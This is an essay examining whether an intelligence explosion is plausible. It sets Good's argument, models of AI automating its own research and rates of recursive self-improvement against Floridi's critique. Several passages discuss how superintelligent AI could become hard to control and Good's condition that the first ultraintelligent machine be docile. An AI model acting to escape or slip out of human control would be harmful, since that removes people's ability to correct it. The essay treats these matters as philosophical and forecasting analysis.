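# Is the technological singularity a myth? Floridi's critique and the evidence on an intelligence explosion

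## What is an intelligence explosion, and what exactly is in dispute?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do so much of the work of improving AI that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, though most people know it as the technological singularity, a later name. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and other critics dismiss it as science fiction, but a growing number of researchers, including some at leading AI companies, think it could begin within years.

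The dispute is partly about words. "Singularity" has at least three meanings, "intelligence explosion" has a loose sense and several strict ones, and people on both sides confuse the claim that something could happen with the claim that it will happen soon.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) mainly set out to explain a little more of how the brain works, because he thought the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to know. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument that made the paper famous takes up only a few sentences.

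Good's argument starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. The definition concerns performance and doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to think the way people do.

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at all such activities also beats them at designing machines. Since people, by assumption, managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to design a better machine. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left it implicit that this step repeats. One AI system builds a second, which is better at building AI systems and builds a third, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first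 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises make each machine better than the one before, but they don't specify how much better or how long each takes to build. Suppose every improvement is half the size of the previous one. Each machine still surpasses its maker, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, single out Good's sentence for the same reason. In their models, an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the self-improvement loop.

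Good also assumed more than he needed, because his argument uses only one of the intellectual activities in his definition, designing AI. A machine that was superb at this but mediocre at law or medicine could still start the process. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" progress, in the skills that AI research requires, from "broad" progress, in work of wider economic value.

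### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion before Good's paper. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the remark and added that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

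Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machines. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, identifies a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces, describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a transition that nobody can see past, like the centre of a black hole. Vinge thought this made realistic stories about the far future impossible. Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he named computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain as possible routes to it.

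The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a mass readership with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Drawing on long historical trends, Kurzweil estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

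Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, distinguished three ideas about the singularity in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Accelerating change, Kurzweil's theme, is the idea that technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The event horizon, Vinge's theme, is the idea that we cannot foresee what will happen once minds smarter than ours shape events. The intelligence explosion, Good's theme, is the idea that intelligence produces technology that can improve intelligence, which can then produce better technology.

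The three views are compatible in their mild forms but contradict each other in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's smooth curves to 2099 to predict what machines will do then assumes that the future is predictable, which the strong event-horizon view denies. They also assume that the curves will keep their shape after machines take over the research, but an intelligence explosion would change that shape. So an objection to Kurzweil's curves may not affect Good's argument, and evidence that computers have improved exponentially for decades does little to show that AI research would enter a runaway feedback loop.

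In mathematics, a model has a singularity when some quantity in it grows without limit as a definite date approaches, so that its curve on a graph turns vertical. Some models of AI progress behave this way, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects real progress to. He takes such results as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would look almost vertical before the middle of the century but would still be finite. The objection that nothing can grow to infinity is therefore true, but very few people hold the view it refutes.

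### Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and compute

Superintelligence is the current word for roughly what Good called ultraintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers compares it to a system as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A mind like ours running a million times faster would be superhuman in the weak sense. Strong superhumanity would need a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce one, because a dog's mind run for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. Chan and colleagues note that AI could also surpass people in particular fields, such as mathematics or computer security, long before it does so generally.

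Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Despite the name, a system need not rewrite itself. It may design a more efficient way of training its successor, write that successor's code or lay out a better chip. Ord applies the term even where people still do almost all the work, and even where the gains quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is already under way, so there is no need to argue about whether it is real. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a much more advanced stage, which Scientific American (2026) describes as the point where AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. That stage was still a forecast when Anthropic wrote about it in June 2026.

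Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes three uses of compute, or computing power. Training compute is used to create an AI system, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the finished system. Inference compute matters here because a company can run many copies of one system at once, so the amount it has determines how many automated researchers it can run. Better software lets the same chips do more. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues give an estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

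This is why most recent writing is about software. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware requires factories and data centres that take years to build.

### Why full automation need not mean acceleration

Even when AI does all the research on AI, an intelligence explosion may not have begun. Automation adds researchers, and better AI adds more of them, but the research problems may get harder at the same time.

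Suppose AI systems do all the research, the supply of chips is fixed, and each doubling of software quality lets the same chips support twice as many automated researchers. If the first doubling takes six months, the time each later doubling takes depends on how much more research it needs than the one before.

| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of successive doublings, in months | r | Outcome |
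|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | 1.7 | Progress speeds up |
| 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | Progress keeps its pace |
| 3 times | 6, 9, 13.5, 20 | 0.6 | Progress fades |

AI does all the research in all three rows. Where the work triples while the workforce only doubles, each round takes 50% longer than the last, and progress is very slow within a few rounds. The figures are invented, but the logic is that of the economists' models. In those models, the returns to research effort, r, is the number of times the software's level doubles when the total research put into it doubles. According to Chan and colleagues, progress in a fully automated lab accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and fades if r is below 1. They add that r must eventually drop below 1 because AI will run into physical limits. The important question is how far AI advances before then.

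Full automation may not be necessary for an intelligence explosion either. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some share of the research tasks, yet progress can still accelerate without end if that share shrinks fast enough and the software also becomes more efficient fast enough. An announcement that AI now does all, or nearly all, of a lab's research would therefore not be enough to show whether an explosion is under way.

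Authors also disagree about how much acceleration counts as an intelligence explosion. Suppose a lab's progress speeds up for eighteen months, with no extra staff or chips, until it runs at ten times today's pace and stays there. A year's worth of advances at the old rate would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues would call the eighteen months a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, but they reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Tadepalli would not count the episode either, because that paper's definition excludes a temporary rise in the growth rate. The looser definition is more useful for judging whether to worry, though it is easier to prove things about the strict ones.

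### Four claims that tend to travel together

Someone who says they "believe in the singularity" may be claiming that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it would arrive fast, or that it would be dangerous.

The weakest claim, possibility, is that a machine could far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. It includes no date, and the other claims all depend on it.

The claim that an intelligence explosion is near is a forecast, and forecasts in this field have often been wrong. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the missed deadline doesn't make his argument about machines designing machines any stronger or weaker. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at above 60%, according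 to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast is about automation, and it implies neither superintelligence by 2028 nor, for the reasons above, an explosion.

Another dispute is about how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and whether the loop would shorten that time. Fast progress in AI would not necessarily bring fast change in the world. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

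Whether superintelligence would be dangerous is a separate question. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. Kurzweil, who expected similar developments, thought they would free people from the limits of their bodies and brains and give them control over their mortality. Good expressed both hope and concern in one paper, arguing that human survival depended on building the machine early, but that everything depended on its being docile. Speed makes the danger worse, mainly by leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes, but a superintelligence that took fifty years to arrive could still be hard to control.

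Chalmers's position shows that someone can accept some of these claims without the others. In 2012 he defended the possibility of superintelligence at length and argued that it would come unless something such as a catastrophe or a lack of resources prevented it. For timing, he committed only to "within centuries". When a critic objected that existing AI was a long way from human level, he replied that this might count against forecasts of years, perhaps of decades, but hardly against his. He expected the step from somewhat superhuman to vastly superhuman machines to come "soon after", by which he meant within decades. That is fast by historical standards but far too slow to count as an explosion for Chan and colleagues. A reader could accept Chalmers's whole argument, expect nothing dramatic this century, and disagree with Good only about the date and the word "unquestionably".

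## What does Floridi argue, and is a mere possibility worth worrying about?

Like Chalmers, Luciano Floridi accepts that superintelligence is possible. But he means only that the idea contains no contradiction, and he thinks that kind of possibility is no reason to worry. Floridi, a philosopher of information who now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, first made this case in 2015, when he was at Oxford. He has since repeated and extended it several times, often with the same examples.

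### The critique from 2015 to 2026

Floridi published the first version of his argument in spring 2015, in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L* (H.A.L. stands for "humanity at large") divides the people who argue about "true AI" into two churches. True AI is his name for the kind of machine seen in films, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. "Singularitarians" believe that it is coming. "AItheists" reply that computers only manipulate symbols and cannot think, so there is nothing to discuss, let alone fear.

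Floridi ascribed three dogmas to the Singularitarians: that some form of superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future, that there is a major risk it will dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a primary responsibility to prevent it or make sure it is benign.

In his Financial Times column *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) left out the churches and criticized Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by name. Later that year, he brought the churches back in an Aeon essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, and quoted Good's argument about machines that design better machines. The fullest version is *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022), which includes three arguments missing from the 2015 text, about a teapot, a vampire and the history of flight.

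In 2022 he also loosened the first dogma, so that Singularitarians believe superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". Floridi himself accepts the dogma in that form, because he says true AI is not logically impossible. The 2015 wording is a better target because it describes a claim that many people make and he rejects.

The three dogmas concern whether superintelligence will arrive, whether it would be dangerous and what we ought to do about it. They leave out Good's idea that AI could speed up its own improvement. Floridi quotes Good but never examines the step from one machine to a better one. If his arguments are right, the process never starts and its speed doesn't matter, but they give no basis for estimating how fast it would go if they are wrong.

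Floridi places himself between the two churches, in what he calls "the boring middle". He agrees with the AItheists that existing machines have no intelligence. But he thinks they are wrong to conclude that AI is unimportant, because machines can outperform people at more and more tasks without being intelligent, and this changes how we live and how we see ourselves. On the probability of superintelligence, however, he is close to one extreme. He calls true AI "utterly implausible", and in 2022 he wrote that it was not going to happen, so someone who agreed with him would make the same plans as someone who thought it impossible.

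His view has hardly changed since. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he compared the singularity to astrology and recommended joking about it rather than debating it seriously, because an astrophysicist who debates an astrologer lends the astrologer credibility. In December 2026 the Brazilian institute IHU carried another interview, Garcia's *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, which takes its title from Floridi's description of the AI apocalypse theory as a mixture of misinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. He still called the change that AI brings surprising and objected to the word "intelligence".

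### The Four Horsemen

Hawking had said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Floridi answered that Hawking was right, but that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, who bring war, famine and death in the Book of Revelation. A statement like "if this happens, we are in trouble" can be true even when there is no chance of it happening.

This is correct, and the conditional alone gives no reason for concern. But a conditional becomes useful once its first half has some real probability. "If this dam fails, the town will flood" is worth acting on even though most dams never fail. Nobody prepares for the Four Horsemen, because there is no evidence that they are coming. The comparison therefore works only if superintelligence is roughly as unlikely as the Horsemen, which is what Floridi set out to show.

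Floridi also conceded more than he needed to. In 2022 he insisted that we *would* be in deep trouble if an ultraintelligence appeared, where Hawking had said only "could". Many people who expect superintelligence disagree. Kurzweil looked forward to it, and Good thought human survival might depend on it. Because Floridi accepts the danger, his case for not worrying depends entirely on ultraintelligence being improbable.

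### Russell's teapot

Floridi's argument that the probability of superintelligence is negligible relies on two senses of "could". If you already feel unwell, you could be sick tomorrow, and that is worth planning for. You could also be a butterfly dreaming that it is a human being, or the heir of an unknown relative who has just died and left you $10 million, but only in the sense that neither involves a contradiction. According to Floridi, people who say that superintelligence could develop imply that it is worth planning for when they have shown only that it involves no contradiction.

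Floridi borrows an example from Bertrand Russell, who in 1952 imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody can disprove its existence, but it would be absurd to demand that people believe in it for that reason. Floridi calls the singularity a case of "teapotism".

Russell's teapot is improbable because we know how teapots come about. People make them on Earth, and in 1952 nobody could yet put anything into orbit, so there was no known way for a teapot to have got there.

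Superintelligence is different because Good described how it could come about, with each machine designing a better one. His argument has gaps, but it is specific enough to test. Also, nobody was trying to launch Russell's teapot, whereas companies are spending heavily to build machines that can do AI research.

Good's mechanism only partly addresses Floridi's objection, because it starts from a machine that already designs machines better than people do, and Floridi doubts that we will ever build one. He asks how an ultraintelligent machine would develop from the skills a car needs to park in a tight spot. He wrote in the Financial Times that existing technology no more leads to full AI than climbing a tree leads to the moon. In 2022 he credited the point, a little uncertainly, to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

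Floridi's tree analogy is a good answer to anyone who treats every new gadget as progress towards superintelligence. A self-parking car is very weak evidence that machines will ever do research. Its ability to park also doesn't improve the next car's software, but a machine that writes software or runs experiments can help build its own successor. Those are the abilities that matter for Good's argument. A tree also has a visible top, but Floridi doesn't identify a level of ability that existing methods can't exceed, so the analogy illustrates his conclusion without supporting it.

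Another of Floridi's comparisons has a similar weakness. He wrote that true AI is possible in the way that a calculation lasting longer than the universe is possible. We can work out how long such a calculation would take by dividing the number of steps by the computer's speed, but he offers no such count for intelligence. The human brain runs on a modest amount of matter and energy, so at least human-level intelligence doesn't need astronomical resources.

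### Better safe than sorry

Floridi says he has heard people at specialist conferences argue that we should worry about the singularity because it is better to be safe than sorry. He answered that, by the same logic, you should always carry a wooden stake in case you meet a vampire.

A standard way to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, then compare how much the precaution would reduce this expected harm with the resources it would require. Chalmers made a rough judgement of this kind three years before the first version of Floridi's critique. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now.

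Suppose that superintelligence, if it arrives this century, has a one-in-ten chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a hundred researchers could reduce that danger by one part in a thousand. At Chalmers's 1% probability of arrival, the expected number of deaths is 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1, or 8 million, and the researchers' work would save an expected 8,000 lives. The figures are invented, but they show how much the expected number of deaths depends on the probability of arrival.

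| Chance of superintelligence this century | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 80 |
| 1 in a million | 800 | 0.8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0008 | Practically none |

In the first row, the research easily justifies a hundred careers. In the last, it makes as much sense as the wooden stake. Chalmers and Floridi could therefore agree on the method and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about which row we are in. Floridi never gives a probability, and "utterly implausible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a trillion. On these assumptions, the research stops being worthwhile only if the probability is below about one in a million, and it is hard to be that confident about a century of technology.

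The other inputs are open to challenge too. The research might achieve nothing, which would make every entry in the last column zero. Chalmers accepted this, but replied that we can't judge whether thinking about the problem would help until we have done a lot of it.

A more serious objection is that the method can justify almost anything. The table counts only people alive today. Suppose we also count 10 million billion people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of superintelligence gives 1,000 expected deaths, more than the table's one-in-a-million row. The same reasoning works for vampires if someone claims that they might wipe out humanity. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a huge reward. The mugger can outweigh any doubt Pascal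 has about his honesty by promising a larger reward.

There is no agreed solution. We could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary. Precautions can also backfire. Musk, one of the most vocal of the people whose fears Floridi mocked, co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 with the stated aim of making AI benefit humanity. OpenAI went on to build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. When the probabilities are minute, we usually can't tell whether acting on them would reduce the danger or increase it.

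So Floridi is right about people who say that the chance may be tiny but the stakes are enormous. Chalmers's argument, by contrast, depends on a probability of about 1%, which is in the range of risks that people insure against, and he asks for a hundred researchers. But he needs some reason to think that 1% is a sensible figure, and the fact that nobody can rule out superintelligence isn't one.

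### Flight, and "not yet"

A colleague in Floridi's department once suggested that we should take the singularity seriously because people had been wrong to think flight impossible. Floridi objected that the argument has the form "people thought A impossible, A happened, therefore B may happen", and that B can be anything, including immortality.

This point is logically unanswerable, but the flight example supports more than Floridi allows. Before anyone built an aeroplane, birds had shown that something heavier than air could fly. People who called flight impossible were underestimating what engineers could do with an effect that already existed in nature. No person has ever been immortal, so engineers have nothing comparable to copy. Intelligence is more like flight, since human brains exist. But the comparison supports the possibility of machines with roughly human abilities better than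 that of superintelligence, because we know of no natural example of a mind far beyond our own.

Floridi also uses the history of bad predictions, but to cast doubt on forecasts of superintelligence. He notes that Bill Gates expected the end of spam by 2006, and that Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, expected the internet to collapse in 1996. Such failures are as much a reason to trust experts less when they rule out superintelligence as when they forecast it.

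A week after the Financial Times column, The Next Web published a direct reply, *Just because robots can’t enslave us today doesn’t mean A.I. will be* (2016), which makes one good criticism. Floridi had claimed there was no progress towards passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. As evidence, he cited a contest in which a judge said that a car could not fit into a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The winning program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. The Next Web objected that one silly answer proves very little, and that the same program had scored 107 out of 120 for the relevance, correctness and clarity of its answers. Language models now handle questions like the one about the car easily.

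The reply's main argument is weaker. It is that something could still happen even though it hasn't yet, which is also true of the teapot. To argue for a real probability, the article lists famous people who are worried and then appeals to "the unrelenting logic of Moore's Law", which it describes as a doubling of processing power every 18 months.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, and it holds only as long as engineers keep finding ways to shrink them. Floridi had mentioned this in his column, and had noted that Gordon Moore himself thought the trend was becoming unreliable. Whether growth in AI must level off doesn't depend on transistors alone. Floridi had also written that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. He gave the example of his robot vacuum cleaner, which might clean better every year but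 would never book itself a holiday with his credit card. The Next Web called his questioning of the law strange but answered neither point.

Answering the second point would require showing that more computing power makes machines more capable, and by how much. Even then, people would still be the ones improving the chips, whereas Good's argument is about machines that do the improving, and it could hold even if only software improved. His argument therefore depends little on Moore's law, and Floridi's criticisms of that law don't refute it.

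Floridi treats the words "not yet" as more alarming than The Next Web does. In 2022 he complained about experts who answer questions about true AI with "not yet" or "not for a long time". He wrote that if something like the Terminator were merely not possible for a long time, "we should panic. Immediately." He thinks the right answer is that, to the best of our knowledge, it will never happen. But Chalmers's "within centuries" is a "not for a long time" answer. By Floridi's own account, even a slow and distant route to superintelligence would justify alarm, so he needs an argument that covers the distant future as well as the present.

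### Building what nobody understands

Floridi argues that we have no idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains and intelligence. He made this argument in 2015 and repeated it almost word for word in 2022.

In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had already argued that designing a greater-than-human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers named several routes that would not require it. One is to copy a brain in enough physical detail that the copy works, then develop the theory by experimenting on it. Chalmers guessed that it might take a century to simulate the brain's cells and their connections, another to capture whatever else mattered inside the cells, and a third to add a body and an environment. He admitted that these estimates were not scientific.

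Other routes use a search process instead of a design. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, by keeping the variations that worked. People have often done something similar. Engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them. Floridi quotes a spoof from The Economist to mock people who extend growth curves for ever, and it contains another good example. Farmers more than doubled the average weight of a turkey between 1929 and 2014, largely through selective breeding. Breeders could do this without knowing how a turkey's genes control its growth, because they could weigh the birds.

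In machine learning, a programmer specifies a goal and a procedure for improvement, and the system finds its own way of reaching the goal. Floridi describes how AlphaZero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became better than any human player. Its makers did not have to know how to play Go that well. He compares this self-play to a pair of knives that sharpen each other.

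These examples refute the general claim that nobody can build what they don't understand, but they don't show that true AI is within reach. Searching without a theory works when you can recognise success and make enough attempts. Breeders could measure their results with scales, and AlphaZero had the rules of the game to determine who had won. There is no comparable test for general intelligence, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

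Chalmers discusses another weakness of the evolutionary argument. Even if evolution almost never produced intelligent beings, any beings who wondered about the question would live on one of the rare planets where it had. Our own existence therefore tells us less than it seems to about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Octopuses provide evidence that avoids this problem. They evolved a degree of intelligence separately from us, which suggests that at least some of the steps toward intelligence evolve fairly easily. Chalmers nevertheless gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on the argument from copying the brain.

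Floridi sometimes adds that mathematics limits what any computer can do. The Aeon essay, in a passage that Futurist Gerd's *True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible says Luciano Floridi* reproduces, mentions undecidable problems, for which no algorithm can always give a correct yes or no. But this limit would stop machines from far surpassing people only if people could solve such problems, and Floridi doesn't argue that we can. Chalmers made a related point against the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord. He argued that if ordinary computation can produce minds, then mice, apes and Einstein all fall within its limits, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near those limits.

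Our ignorance also isn't clearly reassuring. If we don't know what intelligence requires, we can't say with much confidence how far away it is. And if someone reaches it by search, without a theory, they may not understand what they have built well enough to control it. For Good, everything depended on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile, so a machine that nobody understood would be worrying.

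### What would change Floridi's mind?

Floridi calls Singularitarianism irrefutable because, like other faiths, it is "unconstrained by reason and evidence". Soon afterwards he describes the evidence that would make him reconsider. He writes that we should not act on the mere possibility of superintelligence unless someone can point to something "in our current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" that makes its emergence "even remotely plausible".

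The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they are partly compatible because a claim can be impossible to refute but easy to confirm. One clear photograph would prove that Russell's teapot exists, even though no amount of searching could prove that it doesn't. "Superintelligence will arrive some day" is also impossible to refute, because it sets no deadline, but a prediction with a date can fail. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century already has. Floridi accuses Singularitarians of choosing dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong, yet he mentions Kurzweil's prediction that true AI would be available in 2029. If findings in computer science can also make superintelligence more or less plausible, then belief in it need not be a matter of faith, even if it is for some believers.

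Floridi's standard is fairly generous. He asks only for a reason to find superintelligence remotely plausible, not for a blueprint, a theory of the mind, or proof that it is likely. The reason has to come from computer science, so the worries of famous people and stories about flight don't count. It also has to rest on what we understand now or can foresee, so the answer may change as the field does. In 2022 he judged that nothing met the standard, but that judgment was about the AI of the time and can't be applied to later systems without examining them.

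Even strong evidence for an intelligence explosion might not convince Floridi. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, but Floridi holds that machines can outperform people at any number of tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". He could watch a machine surpass every human researcher at designing AI, as Good described, and still deny that it was ultraintelligent.

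## Must a machine understand anything to improve AI?

Floridi explains AI's success without mentioning intelligence, so he can deny that a machine that designs AI brilliantly is intelligent. His explanation fits recent AI better than his arguments about teapots and vampires do, but it is less of an obstacle to Good's argument than Floridi thinks.

### Agency without intelligence

According to Floridi, AI has separated agency, which he defines as the power to complete tasks successfully, from intelligence. Until recently, only people could play good chess, so anything that played it well had to be intelligent. Now machines can do it with no understanding, intentions or mental life. His usual example is a dishwasher. You and the machine both produce clean plates, but nobody thinks the machine works as you do or knows what a plate is.

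Floridi attributes this success partly to the way we have "enveloped" the world. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach, and engineers arrange everything inside it to suit the robot. A dishwasher is a small envelope, a closed box with racks that hold the plates where the water will hit them, so nobody had to build a robot that could wash dishes at a sink. Floridi thinks we have done something similar on a huge scale by filling our surroundings with sensors, devices and data. He writes that memory outperforms intelligence in cases like route-finding, where software can find the fastest way to the office because people have already turned the roads into data.

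Floridi argues that current and foreseeable machines have zero intelligence, the same as an abacus. He therefore rejects the argument that machine intelligence is low but growing, so true AI must come eventually. However many zeros you add, he says, the total is still zero.

Zero doubled any number of times is still zero, but this arithmetic applies only to intelligence in Floridi's sense. Machines' agency is above zero, and he expects them to perform more and more tasks, including some that are beyond us. Any positive ability that doubles ten times grows about a thousandfold. The arithmetic would therefore rule out an explosion only if intelligence in his sense had to grow.

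### Searle's stronger claim

The philosopher John Searle went further in a thought experiment published in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant it as proof that digital computers could never understand language or think. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside send in questions in Chinese. By following the instructions, the person inside sends back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of them. Searle thought a computer was in the same position, with syntax (rules for combining symbols according to their form) but no semantics (a grasp of what the symbols are about).

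Floridi thinks true AI is possible in principle, whereas Searle thought running a program could never be enough to produce a mind. They also disagreed about agency. In 2014 Searle reviewed Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution* alongside *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superintelligent machines could destroy us. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle as saying that these machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Floridi agrees that they would have no intelligence, but his whole theory depends on machines having agency.

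In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Floridi called Searle's review "astonishingly shallow". He agreed that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but said the pressing question was what our environments were enabling them to achieve. Searle replied that the information in a book or a computer exists only because conscious people can interpret it. He therefore saw no revolution comparable to those of Copernicus and Darwin, who had discovered facts that are true whatever anyone thinks. Floridi wrote in 2015 that he agreed with much of Searle's view, but that people who overreact to talk of true AI end up treating computers as electric typewriters.

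Neither man's position settles what a computer can achieve. Searle may be right that the symbols in a computer mean nothing to it, but if the computer outputs a better way to train AI systems, that method will still work. His thought experiment depends on the person in the Chinese room giving good answers. If people outside asked how to write a better instruction book and got good answers, they could use them to improve the room.

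Adriana Braga and Robert Logan make a related argument in a 2017 paper, reprinted in *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga 2020). They argue that human intelligence includes imagination, emotion, purpose, values and humour, and that it requires a sense of self, which computers lack. They conclude that no computer will ever be more intelligent than a person.

They admit their list is subjective. They also accept a reviewer's point that a technological singularity is possible without duplicating human intelligence, and say only that this is not their subject. But Good was writing about that possibility, because he defined his machine by how well it performs.

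Braga and Logan make one claim that bears on Good's argument, that AI under human guidance will always be more productive than AI working alone. If so, people would remain in the loop and might limit its speed. As evidence, they later described how physicists nearly missed the first gravitational wave from two merging neutron stars. Automated software had rejected the signal at one detector because of a glitch, and a scientist, Reed Essick, found it by going through the data himself. This shows that people can catch a program's mistakes, but one case can't prove that AI will always do better with human guidance. Floridi's account of Go includes a counterexample. AlphaGo drew on a database of about 30 million moves, while AlphaZero had only the rules and became the stronger player.

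### What Good's argument needs

Chalmers avoids objections like Searle's by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour for the purposes of his argument. He writes that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious or "truly" intelligent. In *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion started by the user Forumite, another user quotes the relevant passages from both philosophers.

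Searle agreed that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying an aeroplane or winning at chess. He made an exception for the fear that a malicious superintelligence will destroy us, because he thought the malice would have to be real and that only a conscious being can have real malice. This exception concerns the danger of superintelligence. An AI system needs no malice to design a better one, so behaviour seems to be enough for that purpose on Searle's own terms.

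Good's argument can also be restated in Floridi's terms, without mentioning understanding. An agent that outperforms people at every task involved in designing AI should be able to design a better agent, and so on. This version has the same gaps as the original.

A defender of Floridi could reply that a good designer needs understanding. If so, machines without it will fail at some part of designing AI, and we can find out by giving them that work. If understanding makes no difference to performance, lacking it can't slow machines down in improving AI.

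Floridi compares AlphaZero to two knives that sharpen each other. This seems to support Good, since knives don't understand anything. Floridi adds that digital technologies improve by analysing their own output and using it as input for their next operations. So he already accepts that agency can improve itself.

Yet AlphaZero did not set off an intelligence explosion. Playing against itself made it better at Go but no better at designing programs that play Go, because its engineers had fixed the learning method in advance. The knives have the same limitation. They get sharper until the steel will take no finer edge, but the method of sharpening stays the same. For Good's loop to work, a machine would have to improve the learning method as well.

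Floridi's idea of enveloping gives a better reason than his claim about understanding to doubt that a machine could master AI research as AlphaZero mastered Go. Go is an almost perfect envelope, with fixed rules and a definite winner. Parts of AI research resemble it, because the materials are code and data, the experiments run on computers, and researchers can often measure whether a new training method beats the old one. It is harder to score a decision about which idea to pursue for the next six months, or a guess about whether a result on a small model will hold for a large one.

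The range of tasks that machines can do without understanding can grow, though. People have adapted much of the world to suit computers, which Floridi calls enveloping, and machines that write software can do some of that work themselves. His account therefore allows for an explosion of agency, at least where success is easy to check. Whether the growth would be explosive depends on the returns to research effort, which his theory does not cover.

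### The aubergine bet

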